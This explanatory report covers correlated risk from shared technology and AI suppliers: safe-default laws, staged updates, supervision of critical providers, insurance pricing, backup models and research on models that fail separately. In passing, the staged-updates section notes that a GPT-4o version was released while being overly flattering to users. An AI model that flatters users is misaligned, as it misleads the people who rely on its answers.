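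An outage at one AI provider may have overloaded others on a small scale on June 4, 2024, when Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble on the same morning as a ChatGPT outage. Journalists suggested that ChatGPT's users had overloaded the other two, but the companies did not confirm it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 put less strain on the alternatives, because Anthropic's customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which most of them had been using the week before.

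## Ways to reduce shared exposure

Most remedies change only one of the numbers behind a mass failure. The table assumes that 1,000 firms use the supplier from the earlier example, which fails one year in 50 and harms 40% of its customers each time. It shows how each remedy changes a firm's yearly chance of harm, $p$, and the correlation between firms, $r$.

| Change | $p$ | $r$ | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
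| None | 0.8% | 0.40 | 400 firms, one year in 50 |
| The supplier fails half as often | 0.4% | 0.40 | 400 firms, one year in 100 |
| Each failure harms a tenth as many customers | 0.08% | 0.04 | 40 firms, one year in 50 |
| Firms split evenly between two equally good suppliers | 0.8% | 0.20 | 200 firms, about one year in 25 |

Government supervision aims to make suppliers fail less often. Safe default settings, staged updates and limits on suppliers' access reduce the share of customers that one attack or mistake can harm. When firms use different software, suppliers and models, the largest failures become rarer, but each firm's own risk stays the same or rises. Insurance changes who bears the loss, but does not directly change how often failures happen or how many customers they harm.

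### Safe defaults by law and by pledge

Since April 29, 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, routers and smart speakers. Passwords like these let the Mirai malware spread in 2016. Each device must now come with its own password or make the buyer choose one, and makers can't comply by numbering passwords in sequence. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

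The ban applies only to new sales. If owners replace a fifth of their devices each year, more than half of those sold before the ban are still running. Mirai also scanned the whole internet, and Britain is a small part of it. The law may still have effects abroad, because a manufacturer that sells the same camera everywhere may find it easier to change the default password for every country.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force in December 2024, and since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). From December 11, 2027, they must also ship products with a secure default configuration. This requirement does not apply to products already on the market by then unless the maker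 substantially modifies them.

The EU law covers some AI tools. A commercial code editor such as Cursor would have to ship with secure defaults, although regulators would have to decide whether leaving Workspace Trust off counts as insecure. Free software developed outside any business is exempt, which probably includes many of the connectors that link AI models to files and databases. The law also mostly leaves out models that customers reach only over the internet, because these are generally services rather than products. The British ban covers AI only inside consumer devices, such as smart speakers.

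Neither law deals with passwords that a language model writes for thousands of unconnected users. Each such password counts as one the user chose.

The US approach is voluntary. In May 2024, 68 software makers signed the Secure by Design pledge of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its goals include more use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords (Security Magazine, *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers*). CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks companies to make a "good-faith effort" toward these goals over the following year and is not legally binding. It covers business software, including cloud services, so it can apply to hosted AI tools that the British and EU laws mostly don't cover, but only if their makers sign.

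The pledge had 367 signers in June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Its effect is hard to judge because the signers report their own progress. Halfway through the first year, Jack Cable said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it was already having significant effects, but he was not neutral, because he had helped lead the program. The companies that sign are also likely to be those that already planned to improve.

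The best evidence that safe defaults work still comes from Microsoft, where organizations using the safer default suffered 80% less compromise. This is a reason to expect more from the EU's duty, once it applies, than from a pledge.

### Staged updates and limited access

A supplier that releases an update in stages sends it to a small group of computers first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A random 1% would still include some computers at almost every large customer, but an airline that loses 100 of its 10,000 computers can usually keep flying.

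Since April 2025 Microsoft has required the security companies in its Windows partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It has also been building a way for their products to run outside the core of Windows, so that a fault is less likely to crash the computer.

Releasing updates in stages catches only faults that show up quickly. The SolarWinds back door caused no visible trouble, so a first group of customers would have noticed nothing. OpenAI tried a version of GPT-4o on a small group of users and missed that it was too flattering. Staging also delays repairs, so if attackers are already using a flaw, the last customers to get the fix stay open to attack for longer.

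Limits on access help when an intruder gets in through a supplier. After the 2025 theft of access tokens from the sales tool Drift, the sign-in company Okta reported that intruders had tried one of the tokens on its Salesforce account. They failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. This is one company's account, so it doesn't show how well such limits work in general, and Okta's limit depended on a setting that each customer had to turn on. A supplier can also hold fewer records, or delete them sooner, which lowers the attacker's gain per victim, $g$.

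### Supervising critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, lets EU financial supervisors directly oversee critical technology suppliers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the criteria for choosing these suppliers include how much a large failure would harm the financial system, how important the supplier's customers are, and how concentrated their reliance is. These criteria are mostly about $r$, so an unreliable supplier whose only customer is one small bank would not qualify.

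European supervisors identified their first 19 critical suppliers by collecting registers of financial firms' technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Such registers are useful in themselves because almost nobody outside finance can see which firms share a supplier. But a bank may still overlook an AI developer whose model it uses through another company's software.

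The EU list still has no specialist AI developer, but officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. Officials gave no timetable.

Britain has its own regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designated four cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle) from July 13, 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more suppliers on November 17. In January a committee of MPs had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. With less than a month left, it has designated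 the cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out the Bank's view in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that an AI provider could qualify if its failure threatened financial stability. The evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that risk could grow quickly.

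Both lists include companies that sell foundation models through their clouds. The models may still fall outside British supervision, which covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

It is too early to tell whether supervision reduces failures. EU supervisors can inspect suppliers, make recommendations and in some cases impose fines, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the supervisors will have over cloud companies.

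The potential benefit is substantial. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) puts the share at about a third for technology failures of all kinds at EU financial firms. Like Verizon's figures for breaches, these shares do not measure how many firms failed at once.

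### What correlation does to the price of insurance

An insurer's premiums have to cover its average loss, but its reserves have to cover its worst year. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a breach that costs $1 million. The average loss is $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm, whatever the correlation. The insurer also needs capital for bad years, and investors want a return on it. Ignoring running costs, the premium is

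$$pL + c\,\frac{W-npL}{n},$$

where $L$ is the loss per breach, $n$ the number of firms, $W$ the total loss the insurer must be able to pay in a bad year and $c$ the return investors want.

If breaches are independent, the insurer will have no more than 19 breaches in all but about one year in 200, so $W$ is $19 million. With a 10% return, the premium is $10,900. If instead $r$ is 0.1 because about 109 firms suffer breaches together roughly one year in eleven, $W$ is at least $109 million. The premium then almost doubles to $19,900, although the average loss is the same.

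Insurers limit what they pay after widespread events. Many cyber policies exclude failures of the power grid or the internet. In 2021 the insurer Chubb introduced separate terms for events that hit many firms at once, such as an attack through a common software supplier. It can set a lower payout limit for these events or make the customer bear more of the loss. It can also pay less when the customer has left a known software flaw unpatched for more than 45 days. This gives customers a reason to patch, so insurance can sometimes reduce the share of firms exposed.

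War exclusions in insurance policies changed after the NotPetya cyberattack. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023, partly because the old wording did not clearly cover such an attack. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, had already told its members that standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, starting March 31, 2023.

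These limits leave much of the loss with the victims. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion that the CrowdStrike crash cost large US companies, partly because policies had low limits and companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss. Some insurers pass part of their losses in the worst years to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a big enough event occurs. Beazley sold the first one for cyber risk in January 2023, for only $45 million.

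Insurance coverage for AI depends on the kind of policy. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a single AI provider's mistake. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

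Cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying in August 2026 how their policies cover AI. The difference may arise because liability insurers fear many lawsuits over bad advice or false statements by AI, claims they have little experience pricing. Cyber insurers already cover outages and thefts, whether or not AI is involved.

### When a second model helps

A second provider is most useful in an outage, because two providers with independent outages would be down at the same time for only minutes a year. If a model is withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was, the backup has to come from another company, ideally one that the same government order could not reach. The European Central Bank advises financial institutions to map their reliance on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks among several of them, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

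A backup provider helps less if everyone has chosen the same one. If all the customers of a provider with 40% of the market switched to one with 27%, the second provider would have to handle about 2.5 times its usual load. A downloaded model avoids this problem. It may be weaker than the hosted one, but that may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a few days.

Adding a second model can raise or lower a firm's risk from attacks, depending on how the firm uses it. Suppose an attacker's input breaks each of two models 10% of the time, and an input that breaks one breaks the other half the time. If the firm uses the models for separate jobs and the attacker tries both, the chance that at least one breaks rises to 15%. If both models must approve an action before the firm's software takes it, the chance that the attack succeeds falls to 5%, or to 1% if the models' weaknesses are unrelated.

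Requiring two models to agree also roughly doubles the cost and blocks some legitimate work. It does little about errors that the models share, so a firm that wants fewer mistakes may do better to spend the money on a single, more accurate model.

### Training models to fail separately

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether developers could make models less likely to share errors. In their setting, several firms share one dataset, and each uses a model to make a decision about the same people, such as whether to grant a loan. The goal is to make every model accurate while limiting the *conjunctive error*, the chance that all the models are wrong about the same person.

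Models trained on the same data can fail together when that data contains no useful example. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that deserves loans but looks unusual. A random dataset of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then refuse that group's applicants. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 cases, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

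Errors can also come from chance within training, such as the order in which a program sees the examples. In that case, training again on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes these choices, may give a different answer. The guarantee requires a *replicable* method. This is one that, with the same seed, gives the same answer about a person for two different datasets from the same population, with probability at least $1-\rho$. If $e$ is the chance that a single training run gets that person wrong, and $e$ is below one half, then for $k$ separately trained models

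$$P(\text{all } k \text{ wrong}) \le (2e+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for all but a share $\sqrt{\rho}$ of possible datasets.

The proof first bounds the share of seeds that usually give the wrong answer. Such a seed is wrong on at least half of all datasets, so this share is at most $2e$. Because the method is replicable, on most datasets no more than a share $\sqrt{\rho}$ of seeds depart from their usual answer. On such a dataset, each new seed therefore has at most a $2e+\sqrt{\rho}$ chance of being wrong, and the chance that $k$ independently drawn seeds are all wrong is at most $(2e+\sqrt{\rho})^k$.

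With an error rate of $e=5\%$ and $\rho=1\%$, the bound on the chance that all three firms are wrong is 0.8%, compared with 5% if they share one model. But the data needed for replicable training grows roughly with $1/\rho^2$, a factor of around 10,000 here. Giving each firm its own dataset takes three times as much data and reduces the chance that all three are wrong to 0.0125%. Cohen and colleagues accept that separate datasets are more practical unless somebody needs replicability for another reason.

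Splitting a fixed amount of data between models can reduce shared errors. In the simplest case, where the model can represent a rule that is always right, two models trained on separate halves can both be wrong on the same input less often than one model trained on all the data is wrong. However, each model alone may be less accurate.

These results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions, not experiments on foundation models. Cohen and colleagues leave the study of models built on shared pretrained components to future work. Training with new random seeds would also not remove a gap or mistake in the public text that rival developers all use.

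### Who would pay for variety

A developer that trained its model on only half its data to make it less like its rivals' would have a worse product that customers had little reason to buy. Firms that use a common product also have little incentive to switch alone. In the earlier example of 100 firms, the only firm to leave the common product raised its own risk by half, and the others gained almost nothing.

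Legal liability could make suppliers pay for more of the harm they cause. CrowdStrike has said that its contract with Delta Air Lines caps its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, while Delta puts its losses at about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. If such claims succeed, suppliers will have a much stronger reason to release updates in stages, though they would gain less from encouraging customers to use a competitor.

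An insurer with many policyholders benefits when they use different products. In the premium example, a firm on the common product pays $19,900. Suppose another firm uses a less popular product with a 1.5% chance of a breach, and its breaches don't coincide with the others. This firm adds little to the insurer's worst year, so the insurer could charge it about $15,000, which would give the firm a reason to accept the weaker product. The insurer would have to know which products each firm runs and what components they contain. It would also have to cover widespread events, because an insurer that excludes them doesn't need the extra capital and so has no reason to offer the discount.

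Supervisors can push organizations to diversify where the market doesn't reward it. In February 2026, EU clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, were under pressure to use more than one cloud company (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). They would bear the extra cost, though much of the benefit would go to the firms that trade through them.

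British regulators are taking comments until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). If the suppliers pay, they will probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, but the fee is likely to be far too small to make many customers leave.
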